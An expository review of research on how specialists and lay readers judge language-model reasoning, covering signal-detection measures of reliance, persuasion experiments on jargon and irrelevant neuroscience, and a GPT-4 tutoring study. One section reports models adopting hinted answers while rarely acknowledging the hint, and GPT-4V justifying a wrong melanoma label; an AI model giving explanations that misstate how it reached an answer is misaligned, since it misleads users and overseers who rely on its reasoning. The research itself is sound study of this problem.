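# Expert and lay trust in the same language-model reasoning

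## What is being compared and how misplaced trust is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show a chain of reasoning along with an answer. The reasoning tends to read smoothly whether or not the answer is right, so readers can't judge the answer by fluency alone. A small body of research compares how this text is judged by specialists, who have training in the subject of the task, and lay readers, who don't. Who counts as a specialist varies between studies. A family doctor is a specialist compared with the general public, but a generalist compared with a dermatologist.

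In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public photographs of skin marks and asked whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. An image classifier gave a verdict, and for some participants GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images, gave the reasons. One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with an irregular look, but the classifier called it melanoma. GPT-4V received that label with the picture and matched the mole to the standard warning signs of symmetry, colour and border. One line of its explanation read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half."

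A lay reader who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign can look at the picture and find the line convincing, but a dermatologist knows that benign moles of this kind are often asymmetrical too. Three dermatologists scored each of the study's explanations for correctness and for how much it would help a diagnosis. Their agreement was only fair to moderate (kappas of 0.42 and 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so training does not produce a single expert verdict on a piece of reasoning. Their scores also can't be compared directly with the public's, because the dermatologists graded text while the public chose a diagnosis.

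### Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows side by side the several forms of reasoning that people see, using one problem, the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, which equals π²/4 − 2. The full reasoning trace is the text that the model DeepSeek R1 produced before its answer. It introduces a symmetry trick, questions whether the trick is always valid, derives it again, integrates by parts and rechecks the conditions before reaching the correct option. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, condensed this trace into a summary of two short paragraphs. The summary keeps the trick and the result, omits the false starts and rechecking, and replaces the integration with a phrase about performing the necessary calculations.

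A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed. Here a third model, DeepSeek V3, received R1's answer with an instruction to explain why it was correct, and wrote a clean textbook proof. The instruction was the same when R1's answer was wrong. GPT-4V's reasons for the melanoma label were also post-hoc, since another system had chosen the label. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries rather than raw traces.

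None of these forms is guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. A post-hoc explanation by a different model cannot do so, and a summary leaves out part of the trace. The trace itself is the best candidate, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence against relying on it. In one set of experiments, researchers put a hinted answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted that answer and wrote reasons for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In other cases, a model miscalculates a quantity, then uses the correct value a few lines later without comment, so some of the work happened outside the text. Barez and colleagues also cite a caution that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they do not argue that traces are useless.

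A cruder test gave a similar result for medical questions. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. That figure probably overstates the gap between the concepts the models named and those they used, because an answer that rests on several findings can stay the same when any one of them is deleted.

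Readers can judge whether an argument is sound, but that does not show whether the model used it. A dermatologist can check whether a lesion's border is irregular and whether the irregularity matters, but cannot tell from medical knowledge alone whether the border affected the model's answer.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is what people say or feel about a model, while reliance is whether they act on its answer. Palod and colleagues measured both. Participants rated the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale and judged each answer correct or incorrect, with 25 cents at stake on each judgement. A person may distrust a model but still take its answer because they have no better one, or admire its explanations but overrule it. A gap between specialists and lay readers on a rating scale is therefore weak evidence that they act differently.

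*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as making a wrong decision by following a wrong suggestion, and underreliance as making a wrong decision by ignoring a correct one.

| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader accepts it** | Appropriate acceptance (rate H) | Overreliance (rate F) |
| **Reader rejects it** | Underreliance (rate 1 − H) | Appropriate rejection (rate 1 − F) |

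H is the share of right answers the reader accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers the reader accepts. The reader rejects the rest, so H and F are enough to work out how often the reader accepts or rejects each kind of answer.

The table sorts cases only by whether the answer is right, but a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, sorted cases by both the answer and the explanation. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases and recorded how often those who received a model's advice adopted its diagnosis. Adoption depended much more on whether the diagnosis was right than on whether the explanation was. Accepting an answer is therefore an imperfect measure of believing the reasoning behind it, though most studies have no better one.

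### Sensitivity and threshold

A low rate of overreliance does not by itself show good judgement, because someone who rejects every answer has an F of zero. To separate discernment from general wariness, researchers use signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. The theory assumes that each model answer seems more or less sound to the reader. Right answers seem sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves. The reader accepts any answer whose apparent soundness is above a personal cut-off.

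Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard reading: the unit is the standard deviation, and at d′ = 0 the judge cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply both to people who take advice from AI:

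d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the curve's area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The reader leans towards accepting if c is negative and towards rejecting if c is positive. The formulas assume that both curves have the same width.

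Take three invented readers.

| Reader | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| B | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| C | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

A and B have nearly the same sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although B's overreliance rate is 45% and A's is 70%. B differs mainly in being stricter about accepting any answer, and so also rejects many more right ones. Comparing overreliance alone would therefore exaggerate B's advantage as a judge. C accepts as many right answers as A and far fewer wrong ones, and is the only one of the three with clearly better sensitivity.

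Small samples make these numbers imprecise. If a participant accepts every right answer, z(100%) is infinite and the formula gives no usable value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds half a case to the count and one to the total. A participant who accepts four right answers out of four then scores 4.5/5, or 90%. With four items there are only five possible scores, so changing a single answer changes d′ a lot. Pooling many readers makes the group average more precise but does little to improve the estimate for any one person.

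Another common measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. It depends on the model's accuracy as well as the reader. If the model is right half the time, 44% of the answers A accepts are wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, the share falls to 16%, even though A has not changed. So false-trust rates from studies with different model accuracies are not comparable.

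### Why a deferential reader can score higher

Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question and the model is right with probability p. A reader can end up with the correct answer in two ways. The model is right and the reader accepts, which happens with probability pH. Or the model is wrong and the reader rejects its answer, which on a yes-or-no question leaves only the correct one; that has probability (1 − p)(1 − F). Added together:

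assisted accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

When the model is right 80% of the time, A scores 78%, B 71% and C 84%. Deferential A beats sceptical B by seven points without having better judgement, because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones and most of the answers B rejects are right. When the model is right half the time, A scores 60% and B 65%. The two tie when the model is right 62.5% of the time.

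Neither A nor B does as well as a person who accepts everything from the 80% model and so scores 80%. A reader improves on a model's accuracy only if (1 − F)/(1 − H) is larger than p/(1 − p), which here is 4. The ratio is 3 for A, 2.2 for B and 6 for C. Under the bell-curve picture, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′. For a reader with A's sensitivity, this is about −1.83, which means accepting 99% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones. Even this threshold yields only 80.4% accuracy. Near-total deference is therefore the sensible policy for weak judges of a strong model, even if their measured overreliance is high.

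Real advice-takers tend to be reluctant to follow advice. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with 1,229 people, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people switched in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicate poor discrimination combined with reluctance to switch. These rates count only cases where person and machine at first disagreed. Counting every match between reader and model would give much higher H and F for the same people, and a lower c, so thresholds from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

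The accuracy formula also needs a change for open questions, such as naming a disease, because a reader who rejects a wrong answer may not find the right one. If r is the chance that they do, the second term becomes (1 − p)(1 − F)r. Specialists will usually have a higher r than lay readers, so they can gain more from rejecting wrong answers, even with the same d′ and c.

### What expertise might change

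One possibility is that expertise raises sensitivity. Specialists would notice steps that do not follow, so they would reject more flawed reasoning without also rejecting more sound reasoning. This would look like the difference between A and C, where F drops, H stays the same, and d′ rises.

Expertise might instead change which surface cues persuade a reader. A surface cue is a feature, such as length, jargon, a confident tone or an AI label, that can sway a reader without bearing on correctness. For example, length might persuade lay readers, while the right technical vocabulary persuades specialists. The two groups could differ in this way and still have the same d′ and c. If this hypothesis is true, experiments that vary a cue and hold correctness fixed should shift each group's acceptance, but in response to different cues. If the correct answers in a study happen to use better terminology,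 readers who respond only to terminology will seem able to spot errors.

Expertise may instead only make specialists stricter. They would then accept less of both sound and flawed reasoning, so H and F would fall together and c would rise, while d′ would stay the same, as between A and B. This becomes overcorrection when scepticism makes specialists reject sound model reasoning more often than their knowledge warrants.

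These hypotheses can all hold at once, and the effect of one can hide the effect of another. Suppose a specialist accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68, more than twice A's, and a c of 0. The specialist scores 80% whether the model is right 80% or 90% of the time, while A's score rises from 78% to 84%. The specialist's stricter bar nearly cancels out the benefit of better judgement in the first case and outweighs it in the second. A study that reported only accuracy would miss the specialist's better judgement.

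Berger and colleagues split people by unaided accuracy in five datasets and found no systematic differences in these measures between high and low performers. This is a first hint that skill does not automatically bring better use of advice. But the advice was a label or a probability, with no reasoning to inspect, and low performers could still be experts, such as dermatologists.

### What a fair comparison needs

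To tell the hypotheses apart, a study has to give experts and lay people the same text and the same task, include both right and wrong answers, and measure how each group scores without help. Few studies do all of this, though some in tutoring and medicine compare the two groups directly.

A study can easily end up showing experts and lay readers different text. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to address a lay person in their experiment with the public, and a medical expert with basic dermatology knowledge in their experiment with doctors. The tasks also differed, with the public choosing between two labels and the doctors giving an open diagnosis. Xu and colleagues warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable. Any difference between the two groups could come from the readers, the wording or the difficulty of the question.

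A study that shows only wrong answers can measure only F, so it cannot distinguish a discerning reader from one who rejects every answer. Likewise, a study with only right answers cannot tell whether a reader is discerning or simply accepts everything. A study also needs enough wrong answers to measure F, which is difficult when the model rarely makes errors.

Measuring participants' unaided scores helps researchers avoid two mistakes. The first is to assume that the reasoning persuaded a lay reader who agrees with a wrong answer, when the reader may have held that view beforehand. The second is to overlook a floor effect, in which a group may seem immune to bad advice because its unaided scores are too low to fall much further. For example, doctors who name the right disease in one case out of ten on their own can lose at most ten percentage points, however misleading the explanation.

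Specialists are harder to study because they may solve the problem themselves, check the answer against their own, and skip the explanation. Palod and colleagues dealt with this by recruiting high-school graduates and giving them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, so that few could verify the answers themselves. That isolates the effect of the text but leaves specialists out. A comparison that includes them needs their unaided answer to each item, so that it can separately analyze the questions a specialist could not have solved alone. A higher d′ on those questions would be evidence that expertise helps people judge reasoning, beyond helping them know the answer.

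## Psychological theory and experiments on how knowledge changes persuasion

Two theories from the 1980s still guide much of the research on how knowledge changes persuasion. One is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes by which a message can change a reader's mind. Readers weigh the arguments themselves on the central route and rely on surface cues, such as the author's credentials or the number of arguments, on the peripheral route. They take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the message through, and ability depends partly on knowing the subject.

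Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model also distinguishes careful thinking from shortcuts. The shortcuts are rules of thumb that people learn from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "long arguments are strong arguments". Readers stop thinking once they feel as confident as the decision requires. They can also use both kinds of thinking at once, so a reader who respects the author may examine an ambiguous argument closely and still read it charitably.

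Both theories imply that effort cannot replace knowledge. Lay readers could not test GPT-4V's reasons as a dermatologist could, however long they studied the mole photograph, so they had to go by something else, such as how medical the explanation sounded. A specialist's acceptance should depend more on the quality of the argument, which in signal detection terms means that knowledge should raise d′.

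Wood, Kallgren and Preisler tested this idea in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985). They measured how much people could recall about environmental preservation, then gave them a message on the subject that varied in length and argument strength. Longer messages were more persuasive to people who could recall little, while people who could recall a lot responded to the strength of the arguments. The researchers did not control how much people knew, and people who know more about the environment probably also care more about it, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

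### How expertise could backfire

Knowledge also gives people more arguments against conclusions they dislike, so careful thought can still be biased. Two other lines of research predict specific problems for experts.

Overclaiming means professing knowledge one does not have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people whether they knew various financial terms, some of which the researchers had invented. The more people believed they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know the invented terms. A specialist with the same habit might accept a made-up mechanism in a model's explanation because it resembles something they once learned.

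People generally give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people discount advice more heavily, and that people discount it more the further it is from their own opinion. Some of this is sensible, because a person who knows more has less to gain from advice. But people can discount advice too much. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. The advice was a number, with no reasoning that the professionals could have checked.

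Overclaiming would lead specialists to accept too much of a model's reasoning, and discounting would lead them to accept too little. Which effect matters more may depend on whether the specialist already has an answer. Specialists discount reasoning only when they have an opinion to defend, while overclaiming is a bigger danger when the topic is just vaguely familiar to them.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

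*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on how readers with different knowledge respond to impressive but useless detail. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it. One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Another version of each explanation added that brain scans linked the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that did not help explain it.

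Weisberg and colleagues ran the experiment with 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts' ratings (recounted in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*). The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained neuroscience.

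This looks like an early case of overcorrection, since the experts could still see the sound reason. But the evidence is thin, because the result compares two groups of about two dozen experts, one that saw explanations with neuroscience and one that saw them without it. The experts may also have been right. They could fairly object to the claim that the curse happens "because of" a brain circuit, and adding a dubious reason to a good one makes an explanation worse. To show overcorrection, an experiment would have to find experts rejecting a correct conclusion, which satisfaction ratings don't measure.

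Väth and colleagues repeated the study online with all 18 of the original findings, collecting 1,624 ratings from 430 people at six levels of expertise. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings most among the least expert readers, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. The coefficients of their statistical model imply the following changes in the odds of a higher rating.

| Expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating when neuroscience is added |
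|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High-school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

For comparison, replacing a bad explanation with a good one doubled the odds. Readers without a diploma therefore gave more credit for irrelevant neuroscience than for a good explanation. These figures come from a straight line fitted through all six levels, so the estimates for the lowest and highest levels are less certain than the overall trend.

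Väth and colleagues again found that experts penalised neuroscience, but the penalty did not differ significantly between good and bad explanations. Experts also did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones significantly better than other people did. These results look more like a stricter threshold that experts apply when they see a suspicious cue than like higher sensitivity. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate their understanding of their own field. The study may also have been too small to detect better judgement, because only 84 participants had a relevant PhD and each rated at most four explanations.

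*Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2019) recruited a larger sample of specialists, 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy, and its results were more favourable to expertise. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. In their own study, where most participants were not experts, the averages were 0.89 and 0.20. The studies used different materials, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that training helps people tell good explanations from bad ones.

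Väth and colleagues also ran a classroom version over more than a decade with 887 biology and biochemistry students, who each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's. These students were not neuroscientists, so readers can penalize needless detail without deep expertise. But the classroom experiment used a single finding, and in the online study ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

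A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found that neuroscience had a mild effect on lay people's judgements, stronger for ratings of satisfaction than for jury verdicts. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) and other studies showed that length alone does not explain the effect. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related finding, that explanations are more appealing when they include jargon from a more basic science, such as irrelevant chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. They could not reproduce it in three preregistered experiments, even with some of the same materials, and they suggest that readers may be changing over time.

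### Famous names in mathematics

Experts sometimes rely on cues about authorship even in mathematics, where they should need them least because a proof contains everything needed to check it. In three experiments reported in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) asked undergraduates and research-active mathematicians how persuasive they found various arguments. Some readers were told that an expert mathematician had written the argument, and others saw it without a name. In some situations, both undergraduates and mathematicians found the argument more persuasive with the name attached.

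Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose that authority matters only when the reader is already unsure whether an argument works. A mathematician who can see that a proof works, or that it fails, doesn't need to know who wrote it. On this account, experts still respond to authority, but fewer arguments leave them unsure enough to need it.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research-active mathematicians judged a purported proof in undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. If specialists can disagree about an undergraduate proof, they may often be unsure about long arguments at the edge of their field.

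Relying on an author's name can also be reasonable. Good mathematicians make fewer errors than most people, so the name is some evidence that the argument is sound. This makes it a weaker example of a surface cue than irrelevant neuroscience. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos report a similar effect for a cue closer to presentation. Mathematicians and successful students were both more persuaded by a visual argument when a passage of text described the picture. The text may have helped some readers understand the picture, but it did not supply the missing proof.

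### Why jargon satisfies lay readers

People who cannot check an explanation may judge it by its jargon, but earlier studies of jargon's effect had conflicting results. Some found that it made explanations more satisfying, while others found that it made them harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, reconciled these results in nine experiments with 6,698 lay participants.

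The first three experiments varied how complete an explanation was. A circular explanation restated what it was supposed to explain, for example that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing how bladder cells replicate. A complete explanation described how this happens: the candle releases chemicals that attach to genetic material and damage it. A minimal explanation fell in between. The materials presented the link to cancer as a fact. Each explanation had a plain version, a version with jargon added, and a version in which jargon replaced ordinary words without changing the length.

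Adding jargon to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing ordinary words with jargon raised it by 0.40, so extra length does not fully explain the effect. For minimal and complete explanations, adding jargon made no detectable difference to satisfaction, and replacing words with jargon lowered it. Jargon also made the text harder to understand, though this effect was too small to be reliable when jargon was added to a circular explanation. Lay readers kept some judgement, since the gain from jargon was less than half the gap between the ratings of circular explanations and those a separate group gave to complete ones.

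Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. For example, readers told that candles change "base excision repair" would suppose that this unfamiliar process links candles to cancer. In the next experiment, with 1,014 people, jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, which accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also raised satisfaction in an experiment that replaced "hydrolysis" with the meaningless word "dryholysis", and in another that presented explanations as social media posts.

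The author's perceived expertise cannot fully account for why jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. Jargon made the author seem more knowledgeable whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it raised satisfaction only for circular ones.

If readers assume that jargon fills a gap in an explanation, making them look for the gap should weaken the effect of the jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo asked 1,026 people a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer. After people tried to answer it, the advantage of jargon in circular explanations shrank. The advantage also shrank among 512 people who had to write their own explanation, and their satisfaction with the jargon-filled version fell by 0.42 points.

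In that experiment, jargon also made people think they could explain the subject better themselves. The researchers analysed the explanations of 374 participants and found that people who had read jargon reproduced any of it only 22.3% of the time. Another 421 people then rated the quality of the explanations. When writers did not reproduce the jargon, their predictions before writing were almost unrelated to the ratings (a correlation of 0.06). After writing, the correlation rose to 0.16, which is still weak.

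These experiments tested only lay readers, but the proposed mechanism has implications for specialists. A molecular biologist who knows what base excision repair is can see whether it links candles to cancer, so the term should not hide the gap in the explanation. A biologist from another subfield, who knows that the term is real but not what it implies, might be as easily satisfied as a lay reader. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that a more informed or sceptical audience might react differently, because the effect probably depends on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant.

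### Numbers as a cue for AI students

Jargon persuades people who don't understand it, but a cue can also appeal to people because of their training. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) provide the closest precedent for this idea in *The Who in XAI* (explainable AI). They showed the same explanations to 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course and to 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education.

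Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots were reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from rewards which action to take in each situation, rather than language models. All three made the same moves and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, and another only announced them, with lines such as "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each action was. Participants saw every robot succeed and fail, then ranked the three on qualities such as intelligence and understandability and explained their rankings.

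Both groups tended to rank the robot that gave reasons highest, but they differed on the other two. Across all the rankings, the AI students' odds of placing the numbers robot higher were about 2.2 times those of the people without AI training, whose odds of placing the announcing robot higher were about twice those of the AI students. The AI students found the numbers robot harder to understand than the announcing robot but ranked it as more intelligent. The people without AI training showed no clear preference among the three on intelligence.

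In their written answers, many AI students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work and thought they could use them to debug the robot. One believed that the "under-the-hood math" made the robot more trustworthy. Some people without AI training were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers, and one wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers. The numbers could show which action the program preferred but not why, and all three robots ran on the same program, so the one with numbers was no more mathematical than the others.

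The AI students' training gave them some reason to expect the numbers to be meaningful, but no way to check whether they were. The students had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, and a few worked out that the robot would choose the action with the highest number. But many read information into the numbers that was not there, which resembles the overclaiming that Atir and colleagues found in finance.

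The study cannot show which group judged better. The robots behaved identically, so there was no right ranking, and nobody had to act on an explanation. The groups also differed in more than AI knowledge, since the students came from a single university and the online participants came from a website for paid tasks. An AI student knows how such programs work, which is a different kind of expertise from a doctor's knowledge of the disease a model is diagnosing.

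### From these experiments to model-written text

The view that expertise raises sensitivity has the clearest theoretical backing. It is also supported by Wood and colleagues' experiment and by the large gap between good and bad explanations in Hopkins and colleagues' study, but Väth and colleagues did not find better discrimination among experts, which is a reason for caution. Ehsan and colleagues provide the strongest support for the idea that expertise changes which cues persuade people. The mathematics experiments complicate that idea because experts and students responded to the same cue. Experts' dislike of irrelevant neuroscience and forecasters' neglect of useful advice both support the idea that experts have a stricter threshold for being persuaded, though only the forecasters were shown to be less accurate as a result.

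Flaws in model-written text are often harder to find than the ones in these experiments. Even lay readers can notice that a 15-word explanation is circular when it contains no jargon. But a reasoning trace may contain one wrong step among hundreds of good ones, and a specialist has to find that step before knowledge of the subject can help. The specialist may stop looking once the first few paragraphs check out.

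Jargon is a poorer guide to quality in a language model's writing than in a person's. People need time to learn technical terms, so using them correctly is some evidence that a writer knows the subject. A language model can use them fluently whether or not its argument holds. Cruz and Lombrozo also raise the possibility that models trained on what people like to read will learn to favour jargon. A specialist who has learned to trust well-used terminology from colleagues could therefore be misled by it in a model's answer. Readers may also interpret the same words differently when they are labelled "AI".

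Most of these experiments asked people to rate how satisfying or persuasive a text was, but people using a model usually have to decide whether to accept its answer. Specialists often have their own answer by then, which leads them to discount the model's. Rating tasks largely avoid this discounting, so they could make specialists look more open to a model's reasoning than they would be at work.

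Cruz and Lombrozo's readers became less satisfied with explanations containing jargon when they tried to answer a follow-up question themselves and found that they could not. A chatbot user can instead ask the model the same question and receive another fluent explanation, without discovering that the first one had a gap.

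## Tutors and non-tutors shown the same GPT-4 explanations

Chen and colleagues gave the same model-written explanations to 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 lay readers from Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and asked them for decisions instead of ratings. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4. The tutors went along with the model less often than the non-tutors, whether it was right or wrong, and were less accurate overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that experts override good advice. Their results show that the tutors were more sceptical, but not that they knew more about praise.

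### The task and the explanations

Lin, Chen and colleagues explain in *How Can I Improve?* that tutors learn to give praise that is sincere, specific and prompt, and that credits the student's effort instead of talent or results. By this standard, praising the effort a student put into an essay is effective, but saying "You are smart!" is not. "Good job!" is also weak because it praises only the outcome.

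Chen and colleagues collected 216 written responses from a training exercise in which tutors praised a student for solving a maths problem. Two senior tutors labelled each response as effective or ineffective, with substantial agreement (kappa = 0.76), and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. This gave 155 effective responses and 61 ineffective ones.

GPT-4 received guidelines and a few labelled examples. For each response, it gave a verdict, a written reason and a copy of the response with the effective parts highlighted. As an illustration of such reasons, sample feedback from Lin and colleagues' earlier system explained that "doing great" praises the outcome and advised the tutor to praise effort instead.

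Both tutors and non-tutors first completed a short training module with guidelines and examples of effective and ineffective praise. They then used five interfaces in varying order, judging 20 responses with each. One interface had no AI help and another showed only GPT-4's verdict, or label. The other three added written reasoning, highlighting or both to the label. In each set of 20, 13 responses were effective and GPT-4's label was right for 16. The first five labels were always right, so that early errors would not discourage people. This probably made both groups more trusting than if they had seen errors from the start.

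### What each group accepted

The table gives overreliance as a share of GPT-4's wrong labels and underreliance as a share of its right ones.

| Interface | Overreliance, tutors | Overreliance, non-tutors | Underreliance, tutors | Underreliance, non-tutors | Accuracy, tutors | Accuracy, non-tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 70.3% | 74.2% |
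| Label and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Label and both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 72.9% | 76.8% |
| Average of all five | 66.0% | 74.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 71.2% | 74.7% |

The top row shows how often participants' own judgements happened to match the hidden label, not how much they relied on it, because they hadn't seen the advice. They made the same mistake as GPT-4 on about half of its errors, so much of the "overreliance" in the other rows is error that would have occurred anyway. The averages in the bottom row, which Chen and colleagues use to compare the groups overall, include the top row. Without it, overreliance is 69.6% for tutors and 79.6% for non-tutors, and underreliance is 18.1% and 10.8%.

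Tutors and non-tutors differed significantly overall on both kinds of error. They also differed significantly with the label alone, with highlighting and with both kinds of explanation, but not with written reasoning alone. This is weak evidence that written reasoning narrows the difference between specialists and lay readers. With written reasoning alone, non-tutors still accepted about five percentage points more of the wrong labels than tutors did, and the gap was 12 points when the same kind of reasoning came with highlighting.

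Across all participants, written reasoning raised overreliance and lowered underreliance (p = 0.004 for each). Highlighting had no significant effect on either, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Tutors show no sign in the table of resisting written reasoning better than non-tutors. Averaged over the interfaces with and without highlighting, it raised overreliance by about eight points among tutors and four among non-tutors, and lowered underreliance by about five points among tutors and two among non-tutors. Chen and colleagues do not report a test of this group difference, and the non-tutors had less room to become more accepting.

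The tutors do not seem to have skipped the explanations. Both groups spent about five seconds longer on each response when the label came with written reasoning, and their times did not differ significantly. Five seconds is only enough to read a sentence or two, so participants either saw very short explanations or read very little of them. The study also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which long predates today's reasoning models. The results therefore apply to brief justifications and may not hold for long reasoning traces.

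### Different thresholds, similar sensitivity

Chen and colleagues do not report d′ or c, but their group averages are enough to approximate both with the signal detection formulas. These averages cover only the four interfaces with AI help. Accepting an answer here means giving the same verdict as GPT-4.

Tutors accepted wrong labels at an average rate of F = (66.0 + 75.0 + 65.4 + 71.8)/4 = 69.6%. Their average underreliance was (20.6 + 15.6 + 20.2 + 16.0)/4 = 18.1%, so they accepted right labels at a rate of H = 81.9%. The z values are 0.51 for F and 0.91 for H.

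d′ = 0.91 − 0.51 = 0.40

c = −½(0.91 + 0.51) = −0.71

The same steps for non-tutors give F = 79.6% and H = 89.2%, with z values of 0.83 and 1.24, so d′ is 0.41 and c is −1.03. The two groups are almost equally sensitive, but the tutors have a stricter threshold.

| Interface | d′, tutors | d′, non-tutors | c, tutors | c, non-tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (match with hidden label) | 0.63 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.43 |
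| Label only | 0.41 | 0.42 | −0.62 | −0.90 |
| Label and written reasoning | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.84 | −1.02 |
| Average of the four AI interfaces | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.71 | −1.03 |

Both groups were more willing to accept a label when it came with written reasoning, and the tutors' threshold for accepting one dropped more. The reasoning did not help either group tell right labels from wrong ones. Sensitivity, which measures this ability, fell slightly, but the change is too small to be reliable.

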